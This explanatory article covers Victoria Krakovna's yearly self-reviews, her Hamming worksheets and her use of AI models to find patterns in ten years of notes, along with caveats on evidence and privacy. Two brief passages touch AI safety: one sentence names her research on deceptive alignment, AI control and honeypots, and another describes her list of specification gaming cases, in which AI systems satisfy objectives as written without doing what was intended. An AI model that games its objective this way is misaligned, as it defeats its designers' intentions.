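# Victoria Krakovna's yearly reviews of her habits and research work

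## What Krakovna records and reviews each year

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. For more than ten years, she has also kept written notes on the problems that slowed her down in her life and work, the habits and tools she tried against them, and how they turned out. She does annual and quarterly reviews and has published part of the result. In 2026, she had AI models search about ten years of these notes for patterns.

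Krakovna studied mathematics, statistics and computer science, then did a PhD spanning statistics and machine learning. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she recalls that during her PhD she got involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people who study how to reason and decide better, and became convinced that AI safety was important. That led her to co-found the institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. After her doctorate, she joined DeepMind's safety team. According to *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, she now works on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if nobody can confirm that it is trustworthy. In particular, she works on honeypots, realistic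 test situations that give a model a chance to misbehave.

In the Future of Life Institute profile, Krakovna says that her work could turn out to be very important or absolutely useless, since she is trying to fix problems with general AI before it exists, and that she sometimes envies researchers with more immediate outcomes. This makes it hard to judge a year of her work by its results alone. It is easier to check whether she spent enough good hours on the problem she meant to work on. Part of her advice to women entering the field is to protect those hours by making room for deep work and not feeling bad about turning down other activities.

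### Annual reviews and resolutions

In an annual review, a person writes about the past year's goals, work and habits to decide what to change in the next. Organisations have long done something similar. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Annual reviews aren't just for organizations* said the exercise helped them clarify their values, come to terms with their shortcomings and set intentions for the coming year.

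A New Year's resolution only sets a goal for the coming year, so the person making it needs no record of the year before. A review starts with that record and draws any goals from it. Make Time's *Let's kickstart your 2025 annual review (free workshop)* describes a switch from resolutions to reviews in 2019, after many years of ambitious resolutions that did not last until February. The model was a simple document that a friend emailed to people each year, with highlights, lessons and goals. This is weak evidence that reviews work better, because it is one person's experience, told in an announcement for a workshop on annual reviews. Goals set in a review can also lapse by February. The review helps mainly a year later, when the next one starts by looking at last year's goals and a lapse is hard to overlook.

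Krakovna gave a small example of how a review differs from a resolution in a forum comment, probably from early 2022. Looking back on what she called a bad year, she concluded that she had responded to difficulty with too much self-judgment. She set an intention to treat herself with more love in the new year and paired it with a daily guided meditation. After a few weeks she felt better but thought it was too early to tell whether the change was stable. A resolution would have included the intention and perhaps the meditation, but not the diagnosis or the provisional check afterward.

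### The records

Krakovna's material comes in several forms, which she began at different times.

| Record | Years | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming worksheets | 2015–2026 | Handwritten answers to a list of questions about the most important problems in her life |
| Annual and quarterly reviews | 2019–2026 | Reflections and exercises, which change over the years |
| Coaching notes | 2022–2026 | Suggestions and ideas from coaching |
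| Accountability notes | 2024–2026 | Notes from meetings with an accountability partner, someone with whom she regularly shares goals and reports progress |

The dates mark the first and last year of each record, and some years in between may be missing. There is also more evidence for recent years, since only the worksheets go back further than 2019 and all four records overlap for the last three years. A problem that seems more prominent after 2022 may only seem so because more records could mention it. When a reader asked whether others could copy her method, Krakovna replied that most people probably have fewer notes, and that the range of years affects the quality of an AI model's findings more than the number of notes does.

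The records also differ in who contributed to them. Krakovna answers the worksheets alone, in her own words, while the coaching and accountability notes come out of conversations and so include other people's suggestions and some evidence of whether she followed them. In her 2026 analysis, she used the worksheets and reviews to identify what her problems had been, and the coaching and accountability notes to identify what she had tried. She also listed significant events in her life over the same years so that she could compare her answers with what was happening when she wrote them.

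Accountability notes help with a problem that the commenter on *Annual reviews aren't just for organizations* also had. The commenter found the review useful but often struggled to stay accountable afterwards, and liked the idea of doing it with a partner. A person can fall far behind on their goals in the year between reviews.

### The Hamming worksheet

The oldest of these records takes its name from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs from the 1940s to the 1970s. Hamming used to ask scientists from other fields what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. According to *The Hamming Question*, a forum entry on the idea, he did this partly to needle them and partly because the question focuses people's attention. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, adapted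 the question to ask people what the most important problems in their own lives are and what is stopping them from working on those problems.

Few people can answer that without help, so CFAR broke it into prompts. The handbook version, which CFAR!Duncan (2022) posted online in *Appendix*, has nine. Workshop participants usually worked through the list to prepare for a "Hamming circle", in which four or five people slowly discussed each person's problem for 20 to 30 minutes. Krakovna's first worksheet is seven years older than this posting, so the wording on her early sheets may differ. Her published summary covers answers to five prompts, all of which have a counterpart in the handbook.

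**The rate-limiting step** is the problem that holds up progress on all the others. The term comes from chemistry, where the slowest step in a reaction sets the speed of the whole. CFAR!Duncan compares solving this problem to wishing for more wishes. The prompt helps a person look past whatever is most annoying this week to whatever makes other things harder. Krakovna's repeated answers over the ten years included focus and confidence.

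In the handbook, **things one does not feel allowed to care about** are good outcomes that a person avoids thinking about because they seem too big or impossible. The handbook pairs them with the reverse, things a person has to care about but would rather not. Krakovna's early answers included mentoring other people. Drawing and writing poetry came up often.

Under **what would "advance the plot"**, the person filling in the sheet treats their life as a novel and writes down the obvious next move. Readers sometimes get impatient when a character clearly needs to talk to the magician but keeps doing something else. The answer can be quite different from the rate-limiting step, because someone may have no idea how to remove a bottleneck, whereas the next plot point is by definition something they already know how to do and haven't done. Krakovna's answers included getting advice sooner and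 delegating more.

CFAR calls **poor substitutes for what one needs** "pica", after the medical condition in which, for instance, people short of iron crave ice cubes. Krakovna's examples include scrolling through social media, choosing logistical tasks over open-ended ones, and joining projects that other people run. The last two look like work, so a log of hours would count them as productive. Recognizing them as substitutes would require asking what they were replacing.

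**"My life is fine except X"** is a prompt meant to be spoken aloud. A person says "My life is fine", waits for some part of them to object, and writes the objection down. Then they imagine setting that problem beside them on a park bench and try again with "Apart from that, my life is fine." CFAR!Duncan estimates that most people meet three to five objections before the sentence feels true. The prompt borrows from Focusing, psychologist Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting vague bodily unease into words. Over the years, Krakovna's answers have shifted from states of mind towards outside circumstances, including the uncertain future of AI.

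The handbook's other prompts are more ordinary. The opening one is a check for anything already obvious, with the suggestion to imagine an identical person and name *their* bottleneck. Another is about the magnitude of effects on oneself and, separately, on the world, which seems useful for somebody whose work is supposed to matter mainly to others. Another is about curiosity, and at the end the person picks the problem that now seems most important.

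Because the questions stay roughly the same, Krakovna can compare her answers to each one across years more easily than she could with free-form diary entries. The drawback is that the prompts are about problems, so a person filling them in will name a bottleneck even in a good year. A word that appears in both 2016 and 2024 therefore doesn't show whether the problem was equally bad both times.

### From answers to plans

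In some years, Krakovna supplemented the worksheet with a bottleneck diagram. She describes writing her problems around a circle on paper and drawing arrows from each problem to those it makes worse. Often one problem is a source, with only outgoing arrows, or a sink, with only incoming ones. A plain list of answers would not show this, because it gives every problem the same standing.

To turn old notes into decisions, Krakovna sorts entries by whether they concern a problem or an approach to one, and by whether it went well or badly. She makes these judgments alone and expresses them in words. A problem she has fixed is something to notice and appreciate, while one that keeps returning despite several attempts needs some thought about why. If an approach once worked and she has since forgotten it, she can pick it up again. An approach that has failed repeatedly probably needs replacing.

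Krakovna's notes repeatedly listed drawing and poetry among the things she did not feel allowed to care about. Mentoring was also on the list in earlier years, and she did end up mentoring people, but she still does little drawing or poetry. She had noticed that new habits tend to last when she attaches them to an existing routine, and she concluded that she should sign up for a class in drawing or improvisation because then she would actually go. Writing the wish down each year had not been enough to fulfil it, but it showed her that she wasn't acting on it and gave her a reason to try a different kind of plan.

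### What she has published

In *New Year Review Resources*, a collection from January 2022, a productivity coach recommends Krakovna's "life review" as an example and template, and finds it easier and more approachable than some of the alternatives. The coach values such templates because they cover all areas of life, including ones people might overlook. The coach also sees a yearly review as a time for people to compare where they want to be in five years with where they are currently heading.

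Krakovna also reviews her research publicly in forum comments, which are separate from her personal reviews but follow a similar pattern. In one comment, probably from around the end of 2023, she revisited a set of open questions about AI risk in light of the past year. Progress on governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year earlier. Researchers had begun to design concrete tests of what models can do, but she thought it remained to be seen how well those tests measured the right things. Deception seemed to her to lag a bit behind usefulness for alignment research, though she warned that this could change. These assessments reflect the state of AI at the time, and AI has changed considerably since.

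Krakovna has also looked back on her own plans and positions. Some time after surveying her team at DeepMind about arguments on AI risk, she reread the section on what the results might imply for the team's work and found that they were now working on basically all of it. She expected that the spread of opinion in the team had also stayed about the same, but she had not rerun the survey and didn't really know. In hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which she had signed, seemed "a bit premature" to her. In an older comment, she agreed that impact measures, which penalise an AI system for side effects, were not very useful for alignment beyond clearing up some confusion, and said she had moved on from the topic.

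## Finding patterns in ten years of notes

*Using AI to analyze life patterns* (2026) describes how Krakovna searched her old notes with AI models, and includes the prompts. Notes like hers often go unread, she writes, and a capable model can find things in them that their owner has forgotten or never noticed. She used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable, both from the AI company Anthropic, and thought they did a pretty good job. She had tried the same thing a year or two earlier, and her impression is that models are getting better at finding patterns that aren't obvious.

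### The procedure

Krakovna had more text than a model can take in at once, so she used two conversations. The first covered her problems, and the second covered how she had tried to address them.

Krakovna began the first conversation by uploading photographs of her handwritten worksheets one at a time. Taking the photographs was the most laborious part of the exercise. She asked the model to transcribe the worksheets and to mark badly illegible words as unclear rather than guess. It still misread some words, which she corrected herself. She recommends making these corrections before going further, since every later table and diagram depends on the transcription. A wrong guess does more harm than a gap because it looks like a normal answer, so nobody has a reason to check the photograph. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent for guided reflection, recommends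 writing prompt rules that a person can verify from the transcript. A person can check Krakovna's rule about illegible words this way, but not her next request, which was to identify key patterns.

She then asked for tables with one row per year, summarising her answers to each worksheet question. The summaries were dense and overcomplicated, and Fable in particular tended to over-compress its findings. Krakovna told the model so and asked for the main insights in simpler language. She also asked for tables of her verbatim answers, which make the result readable and let her check any summary against them. *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* describes the same change in a study that used AI models to analyse what cancer patients said. In a trial run on 20 online comments, the models paraphrased, which made quotes hard to verify, so the researchers rewrote the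 prompt to require exact words.

Next, Krakovna added her annual and quarterly reviews and asked the model to connect them with the worksheets from the same years. She then added her timeline of life events, which she calls optional but helpful, and had the model regenerate the tables with comments on how the events related to her answers.

Krakovna then turned to her bottleneck diagrams, of which she had drawn only a few over the years. The model redrew these digitally and made a table of the number of arrows into and out of each problem each year. For years without a diagram, she asked it to draw one from the worksheet and review, with light, medium or heavy arrows to show how strongly one problem affected another. Then she asked how the loops and the most connected problems had changed.

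In the last stage, Krakovna asked about single patterns, such as how two loops were related. In one prompt, she says she can see how one thing increases a second, but asks why the second should lead to a third. This is a good question to ask about any arrow, since a chain of three words can seem plausible even when one step doesn't follow.

### What she found

Alongside focus and confidence, Krakovna's recurring bottlenecks were sleep, tiredness and anxiety. She made progress on these problems, but new causes also brought them back, so she sees them as somewhat improved overall but not solved.

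The analysis also found three feedback loops, chains of problems that lead back to where they started. In the judgment loop, she underperforms, judges herself for it, feels anxious and performs worse. In the pressure loop, feeling behind makes her do lots of things compulsively. She ends up focusing on small tasks, creates more pressure and feels further behind. In the disconnection loop, stress leads her to ignore internal signals, so she loses touch with what she wants and becomes more stressed.

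All three loops weakened over time. The disconnection loop seems mostly fixed and has not shown up in recent years. The pressure loop has eased now that she sets explicit priorities, though she still sometimes switches tabs for no reason. The judgment loop still comes up, most clearly at work.

Krakovna's bottleneck diagrams from 2015 and 2025 share three points: confidence, anxiety and a "should" mindset (roughly, a habit of treating things as obligations). Working memory, excessive effort and neglecting internal signals appear only in the 2015 diagram, and she considers most of the problems that dropped out solved. The 2025 diagram adds some points related to having children. Neglecting internal signals no longer appears, which fits with the disconnection loop fading, but this is not independent confirmation, since both findings come from the same notes.

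Krakovna now mostly attributes being tired and overwhelmed to the demands of parenting. The most surprising result was that, according to her notes from 2015 to 2017, both were at least as much of an issue before she had children. Parenting therefore can't be the original cause, although it can still be a large part of the cause today. She concludes that the external causes of poor sleep have grown while the internal ones have stayed fairly stable, so the same habits still help.

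Krakovna's overwhelm had a different trigger each time, such as finishing her thesis or balancing research with outreach. She came to see it as a mental pattern that attached to whatever was going on. When she had a lot to do, she tended to feel ashamed of not doing everything, and she felt less overwhelmed in similar circumstances when she let herself drop things. Without the old notes, she could easily have kept attributing each episode to its own trigger.

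### Counting arrows: an illustration

The diagram below is an illustration and not one of Krakovna's own. It has the judgment loop and the pressure loop, in shortened form, with three arrows each:

- underperform → judge myself → feel anxious → underperform
- feel behind → work compulsively → do small tasks → feel behind

A "should" mindset adds two more arrows, one to "judge myself" and one to "feel behind". That makes seven points and eight arrows.

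| Point | Arrows in | Arrows out |
|---|---|---|
| "Should" mindset | 0 | 2 |
| Underperform | 1 | 1 |
| Judge myself | 2 | 1 |
| Feel anxious | 1 | 1 |
| Feel behind | 2 | 1 |
| Work compulsively | 1 | 1 |
| Do small tasks | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The "should" mindset is a source, because it has arrows out but none in. Nothing else in the diagram makes it worse, so the only way to change it is to tackle it directly. Every other point has at least one arrow in and one out. The diagram must contain a loop, because every point has an arrow out, and following the arrows eventually leads back to a point already visited. Finding which points are in a loop also requires following the arrows, since a point in the middle of a simple chain has an arrow in and an arrow out too.

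In a reply to a reader, Krakovna called the loops the most interesting part of the diagrams because they have several places to intervene, and weakening one link weakens the whole loop. Sources like the "should" mindset were often hard to change directly.

As a made-up example, suppose each of the three arrows in the judgment loop passes on 90% of what reaches it. A bout of self-judgment then comes back at 73% of its original strength after one round (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 53% after two. The first bout and all its returns add up to about 3.7 times the first bout alone. Halving the strength of any one of the three arrows lowers that total to about 1.6 times. Halving the arrow from the "should" mindset to "judge myself" would weaken only that trigger, and the loop would still multiply any other trigger, such as a bad week at work, by 3.7.

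The same reader draws similar diagrams but puts a plus or minus on each arrow. Krakovna's arrows only mean that one problem contributes to another, so they can't show something that reduces a problem, such as permission to drop things.

All of this assumes that people can tell which of their problems cause which. Vogel and Jungmann (2026), in *Beyond symptom severity*, tested something close to this with 361 participants, either young people or parents answering for them. Participants picked three to seven problems and rated how strongly each made the others worse. Young people who repeated the ratings shortly afterwards gave almost the same answers. The number of problems predicted symptoms over the next 12 weeks. But once the researchers accounted for that number and initial severity, neither the average strength of the arrows nor the largest total influence of any one problem on the others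 predicted symptoms. This is a reason not to read much into arrow counts, although the study did not look at loops, and a poor predictor could still be a good place to intervene. Drawing the diagram may also help for other reasons, since therapy patients in *Perceived Causal Networks* reported that seeing their problems drawn this way improved their understanding and made them more motivated to change.

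### Would it work for other people?

The reader had kept similar notes for about a decade but had never thought a full analysis was worth the effort of assembling them. They asked how much of the process would generalize and how much was Krakovna's own ad hoc refinement, and said a general chain of prompts would be useful. Krakovna replied that the process was fairly generalizable and could work for many people, and added her prompts to the post.

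*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to her view that the range of years matters most. In the study, AI models inferred people's motivations from several days of computer use. Participants rated the results as fairly accurate and much deeper than plain descriptions of their behaviour. Some errors came from the short observation period. One participant, whom the system had observed only during spring break, said its statements reflected who she was at that moment. Ten years of notes should be much less vulnerable to this problem. A longer record would not prevent other errors. For example, the system treated the time one participant spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for time, but not that this was bad.

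The blogger behind *ai for quarterly reflection* (2026) got a similar result with a simpler method. They had 25 quarterly journal files going back to 2018, in a mix of Swedish and English, and had never read them all together. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for recurring patterns, and found the result "genuinely useful — not life-changing". Both people already had years of notes and were comfortable with AI tools, so their results are weak evidence of how someone starting from scratch would do. Formal studies have a similar gap. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI tools for tracking one's emotions and found that the participants were mostly young and university-based.

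### Tidy stories from thin notes

A model given a timeline of events and a set of yearly answers can easily use one to explain the other. If someone moved house in a year when they wrote that they were tired, the model can write a convincing sentence attributing the tiredness to the move, whether or not the move was tiring.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They gave three language models phone-sensor records and mood reports from college students, and collected 14,922 explanations of days that were unusual for the student. The models often described the day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress or social withdrawal, that the data did not support. More background information did not reliably help, and in one dataset it made no difference. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced the overreach by around 40%.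 The risk was highest when the data were rich enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish it, as seems true of a yearly worksheet plus a list of life events. These were small models, much weaker than the ones Krakovna used, and sensors don't record people's reasons, which she often wrote down. The rates therefore probably don't apply to her case, but the tendency might.

Krakovna also wanted to know how she had changed, which models seem to measure less accurately than differences between people. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had six models score daily one-minute diaries from 108 people. The scores correlated with people's own ratings at 0.42 for differences between people, but only 0.28 for one person's changes from day to day. Changes over ten years are probably easier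 to detect than daily ones.

The weakest evidence is in the diagrams that the model drew for years when Krakovna had not made one. In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) had a small model draw problem diagrams from 46 therapy transcripts and compared them with clinicians' diagrams. The model often added a direct arrow from A to C where a clinician might draw a chain from A to B to C. It also sometimes listed the same problem twice in different words. Experts generally found the extra arrows plausible, and the clinicians' diagrams differed from each other about as much as from the model's.

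Even one plausible shortcut can change the diagram. In the illustration above, an arrow from "underperform" to "feel anxious" would create a new loop with only two arrows, and "underperform" would then have as many outgoing arrows as the "should" mindset. If a person drew one year's diagram and a model drew another's, some of the apparent change between years may come from who drew them. In *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*, Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) also got too many arrows from 77 therapy sessions, and they advise treating such diagrams as hypotheses. When they had three different models vote on each arrow, reviewers preferred the results to those from one model voting with itself. Anyone using Krakovna's method could also have different models vote on each arrow.

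Prompts can also steer the result. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, theories that researchers brought into a conversation shaped the model's later answers, and the model revised its earlier themes to fit one of them. Krakovna named a loop and then asked for more detail about it, so little in the conversation would have led the model to check whether the loop existed. A pattern would be more convincing if it also appeared in a fresh conversation without her mentioning it.

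The findings also need more support than a feeling that they are right. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes people on Chinese social media who found AI fortune-telling "scarily" accurate, and attributes this largely to confirmation bias and the Barnum effect, the tendency to read general statements as descriptions of oneself. Plenty of people would recognise themselves in the pressure loop. The finding about tiredness is better supported, because Krakovna can check it against what she wrote in her worksheets from 2015 to 2017. This fits with *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, a blinded comparison in which models and human analysts agreed most on descriptive themes that speakers had stated outright.

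### Giving private notes to a company

Krakovna's method sends years of private notes to an AI company. Her published prompts don't include a step for removing names, and coaching and accountability notes also contain other people's words. *StorySage* (2025), a paper on an AI system for writing autobiographies, warns that sending personal stories to an outside provider increases the risk of exposing them, and suggests running open models on one's own machines instead.

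Ong and colleagues replaced identifying details in their therapy transcripts with placeholders and ran an open model locally. They gave outside models only the short problem labels, at the stage of drawing arrows. Someone with a box of old worksheets could split the work the same way. Vu, in *AI read my 150 pages of journaling*, used local open models on handwritten journals and was amazed at how capable they had become.

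Removing identifiers can also remove context. Ong and colleagues note that it took their clients' cultural background out of the diagrams. For Krakovna, the hardest document to anonymise would be the timeline of her life, which she singled out as helpful.

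## Judging which habits and tools helped

Krakovna's second conversation with the model was about what she had tried. From it, she identified what had worked, what had failed more than once, and some general rules about herself. She describes the successes as worth trying again or doing more often, so a habit can evidently help her even if she doesn't keep it up.

### Her verdicts

Several of the habits that worked for Krakovna are ways of getting unstuck. She aims for a bad first draft when she has writer's block. Noticing sooner that she is stuck and asking someone also helps. When she feels tense, she writes down what is annoying her, which makes it easier to get moving again. She also found it useful to reflect away from her desk, in a library, park or coffee shop.

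Krakovna usually explains why a habit or tool failed. She blocked out time on her calendar for things she meant to do, but she often ignored the reading blocks at work because project work felt more urgent, and the time alone she had planned for weekends repeatedly didn't happen. She concluded that a reminder isn't enough when there is a mental or situational obstacle. Closing email and chat didn't address the feelings that made her want a distraction, and she often reopened them to get information she needed. Deleting social media apps failed because she could open the same sites in a browser.

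In two of these cases she found something better. Working with only a notebook or a printed article, away from the computer, helped where closing the chat window had not. An app that prompts her to be intentional when she unlocks her phone worked better than deleting other apps.

Krakovna usually attaches her lasting habits to an existing routine. For example, she meditates after breakfast at work and stretches her legs while using mouthwash. Urgent work can take over time blocked on her calendar, but she still eats breakfast. Habits that rely on willpower don't work for her, so she looks for physical solutions, such as a weighted blanket or a place without electronics. Some habits, like avoiding snacks, have to be mental, and these work only if she thinks of the behavior as something she doesn't do, rather than something to do less of.

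She also needs to write everything down, including tasks before she does them, decisions, and her state of mind before she starts work. "Without chain of thought, I am not a general intelligence," she writes, comparing herself to AI models that reason in text before they answer.

The table below adds an example from Krakovna's findings to each of the four kinds of entry that she distinguishes.

| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
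|---|---|---|
| **Problems** | Losing touch with what she wants: notice the improvement and appreciate it | Tiredness: ask why it keeps coming back |
| **Approaches** | Rough first drafts: take them up again | Closing email and chat: look for a different approach |

The table separates whether a problem went away from whether an approach to it worked. A problem can go away without any approach having solved it, and new causes can keep bringing a problem back even when an approach works every time. Krakovna also asked the model why approaches that had worked and then lapsed were hard to keep up.

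### Aversion factoring

Aversion factoring is for tasks that someone wants to do but keeps avoiding. Krakovna writes down what is good about doing the task, what feels bad about it, and any answers to those objections. People usually learn the technique with diagrams, but she found a list easier. She often did the task afterwards.

Here is a made-up example for a researcher who has been putting off sending an unfinished paper to a colleague.

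**Good about sending it:** the colleague knows the field and could tell early on whether the main argument works.

| What feels bad | Answer |
|---|---|
| The draft is embarrassing | Say that it is rough and ask only about the argument |
| The colleague is busy | They can say no, and a two-page summary would take them ten minutes |
| They may find a serious flaw in the experiment | They may, but finding it after another month of work would be worse |

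The first two answers change the task to sending a two-page summary with one question. The third objection is still true after it is answered, and sending the draft will still be unpleasant. If an objection has no good answer, the researcher may be right to avoid the task. A researcher who only blocked out time on a calendar would have treated all of these objections as a shortage of time.

Krakovna says she often did the task afterwards. This is better evidence than a general feeling that the technique helps, because she had been avoiding the task until then. But people may make such a list only when they are nearly ready to act.

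### Hours and results

Most of these verdicts are about how the work went. Counting hours of focused work is a natural way to check them, but it measures the time put in, not what gets done. *New Year Review Resources* includes an idea for a story about someone who can't understand why nothing gets done despite their perfect habits, which turn out to take up all their time.

Krakovna's research shows that hours and results can be only loosely connected. In 2018 she published a list of 30 examples of specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its objective as written without doing what its designer wanted. Contributors added 20 more over the next year and a half. She estimated that she had spent around 10 hours on the list in total. In a retrospective from December 2019, which *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna* excerpts, she wrote that it had "a surprising amount of impact relative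 to how little work it took me". She wondered whether AI safety had other easy wins like this that nobody had pursued.

In a log of focused hours, the list would have counted for less than one ordinary week. Such a log also leaves out other people's hours, and Krakovna credits those who had found and summarised the examples with the hard part. Her verdict on the list has some outside support, unlike her verdicts on habits. One reader replied that when explaining AI risk they used to have to think of an example on the spot, without being sure it had really happened, and now had plenty to choose from.

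Anyone who sets a target for logged hours also risks specification gaming, because the easiest way to reach the target is to count small, comfortable tasks as focused work.

Studies of AI tools have the same difficulty with inputs and results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, like building an interactive dashboard for their data. These tasks count as large time savings but add little to the project.

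Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this into a formula. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work and the other half stayed the same, research output would rise by 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, partly because some of the new code may be barely useful. By the same formula, increasing focused work by a third, from 15 to 20 hours a week, would raise output by about 15% if focused work counted for half and other work didn't shrink.

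### How a useless habit can seem to work

People tend to change their habits when things are going badly. Suppose someone averages 15 hours of focused work a week, and each week's total is independent of the last. After a week with only 10 hours, they start spending Monday mornings in the library. The expected total for the next week is still 15 hours, so the library will seem to have added 5 hours even if it does nothing. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because the result after an unusually bad one is usually closer to average.

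A deadline or a cold can last two or three weeks, so real weeks are not independent. If half the shortfall carries over, the expected total for the next week is 12.5 hours, and the rest of the recovery takes longer. This slower recovery may look even more like a habit gradually taking effect. Comparing the new weeks with the long-run average, instead of with the week that prompted the change, avoids this mistake, but it requires records from before the hours dropped.

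Annual reviews have the same problem on a larger scale. After the bad year that led Krakovna to take up daily meditation, an average year would have felt like an improvement even if she hadn't meditated.

Looking for patterns in many places can also mislead. One self-tracker had 24 daily measures, including sleep, steps, spending and hours of deep work, and calculated the correlation for all 276 pairs over about 90 days. Even if none of the measures were related, about 14 pairs would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance.

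The self-tracker knew this and decided to trust only correlations above 0.3 that were based on more than 30 days and recurred across weeks. These rules can still let chance results through. A correlation of 0.3 needs about 44 days of data to pass the 5% test, so 31 days is too few. Because the matrix covers the last 90 days, consecutive weekly versions share 83 days, and a lucky result will tend to recur for weeks. If a pair had to pass in two separate 90-day periods, and in the same direction, luck alone would produce fewer than one passing pair.

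The strongest result failed for a different reason, incomplete calendar data. Spending had seemed to be higher on days with more calendar events, with a correlation of 0.55 over 59 days, far too strong to attribute to luck even among 276 pairs. When the self-tracker connected another calendar, which added eighteen events to the same period, the correlation fell to −0.01.

Krakovna doesn't calculate correlations, but her ten years of notes still cover many habits that could have seemed to work by chance. If someone tries 40 useless habits on three occasions each, and each has an even chance of seeming to help, about five will seem to help every time. A model asked for "things that worked before" will find those five. Krakovna's reasons give only some protection against this. A habit that worked by luck is less likely to come with a specific and believable explanation, but people are good at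 explaining things after the fact.

### A fairer test

*Understanding Quantified-Selfers' Practices in Collecting and Exploring Personal Data* (Choe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) analysed 52 recorded talks that self-tracking enthusiasts gave at meetups. Beginners often tracked too many things and then gave up, or had too much data in too many formats to analyse. Others recorded symptoms or outcomes but not what might have triggered them. Many experimented on themselves with nothing to compare the results to. One speaker, who suspected that beer caused his allergy, drank a lot of it at a party, felt terrible for days and concluded that he was right.

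Krakovna avoids the second mistake, since her notes are mostly about causes and context, but she doesn't avoid the third. Most of the speakers didn't seem to mind a lack of rigour as long as they were happy with the outcome, which is reasonable if they want to feel better, but not if they want to know why they feel better. A minority were more careful. One doctor compared what he had done just before episodes of an irregular heartbeat with what he did at ordinary times, and identified caffeine and public speaking among his risk factors.

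A person could test a habit such as working on paper in a similar way over 16 weeks. They write "with" on eight slips of paper and "without" on another eight, then draw one each Monday. Because the draw is random, the habit is no more likely to follow a bad week than a good one, so regression to the mean affects the weeks with and without it equally.

Random variation from week to week can hide a useful effect. Suppose weekly focused hours have a standard deviation of 4, so a typical week is about 4 hours above or below average. The standard error of the difference between the two eight-week averages is then 4 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 hours. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, which here means roughly 4 hours a week, or more than a quarter of the total for someone who averages 15. Even a real effect of exactly 4 hours would be missed about half the time.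 Few habits are likely to add that much, but an extra 2 hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, would be well worth having.

More weeks would lower the threshold, but slowly. A full year, with 26 weeks of each kind, would lower it to about 2.2 hours. White, Liang and Clarke (2019) proposed a framework for personal productivity in which people define a goal, track it, analyse the data, improve and then keep the improvement under control. They tried it on one person's academic productivity for a year and concluded that tracking several kinds of data over a long period can give a person insights to act on. A case study of one person can show that this is feasible, but not that the same changes would help another academic.

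*New Year Review Resources* gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to run tests that take as little effort as possible and ideally learn something within a week. Both can be right, because they answer different questions. For many habits, the main uncertainty is whether a person will do them at all. A week is enough to find out whether someone will go to the library, though it can show almost nothing about a gain of 2 hours. *New Year Review Resources* also quotes Tara MacAulay, who tracks time, mood and productivity in detail for three or four days once or twice a year, while varying things like caffeine and sleep. That may turn up ideas, but changing several things at once in so few days makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

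Some of Krakovna's habits don't suit a test in randomly chosen weeks. Asking for help sooner only applies when she is stuck, and a habit that depends on routine would suffer if she kept dropping it. She would also know which kind of week it was, so if she expected paper to help, she might try harder in the weeks she used it or log her hours more generously.

### Misjudging one's own speed

People can be wrong about whether a tool helps even right after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

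Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers recorded their own working times, which showed a slowdown they hadn't noticed. No developer did the same task with and without AI, so none could compare the two directly. Krakovna has the same problem when she judges a week of working on paper, because she never works the same week with a computer. Kwa attributes the developers' mistake partly to inexperience with AI, and Krakovna has much more experience with her own habits. But that experience can only correct her judgments if she has some way to find out when they were wrong.

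The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study that began in August 2025. In it, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

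METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. In the same update, METR (2026) says developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, though the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

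The same thing could easily spoil a 16-week test of a habit. Someone who likes working on paper will be tempted to save their reading for the paper weeks, or to swap a "without" week that falls before a deadline. The weeks with the habit would then involve different work from the weeks without it.

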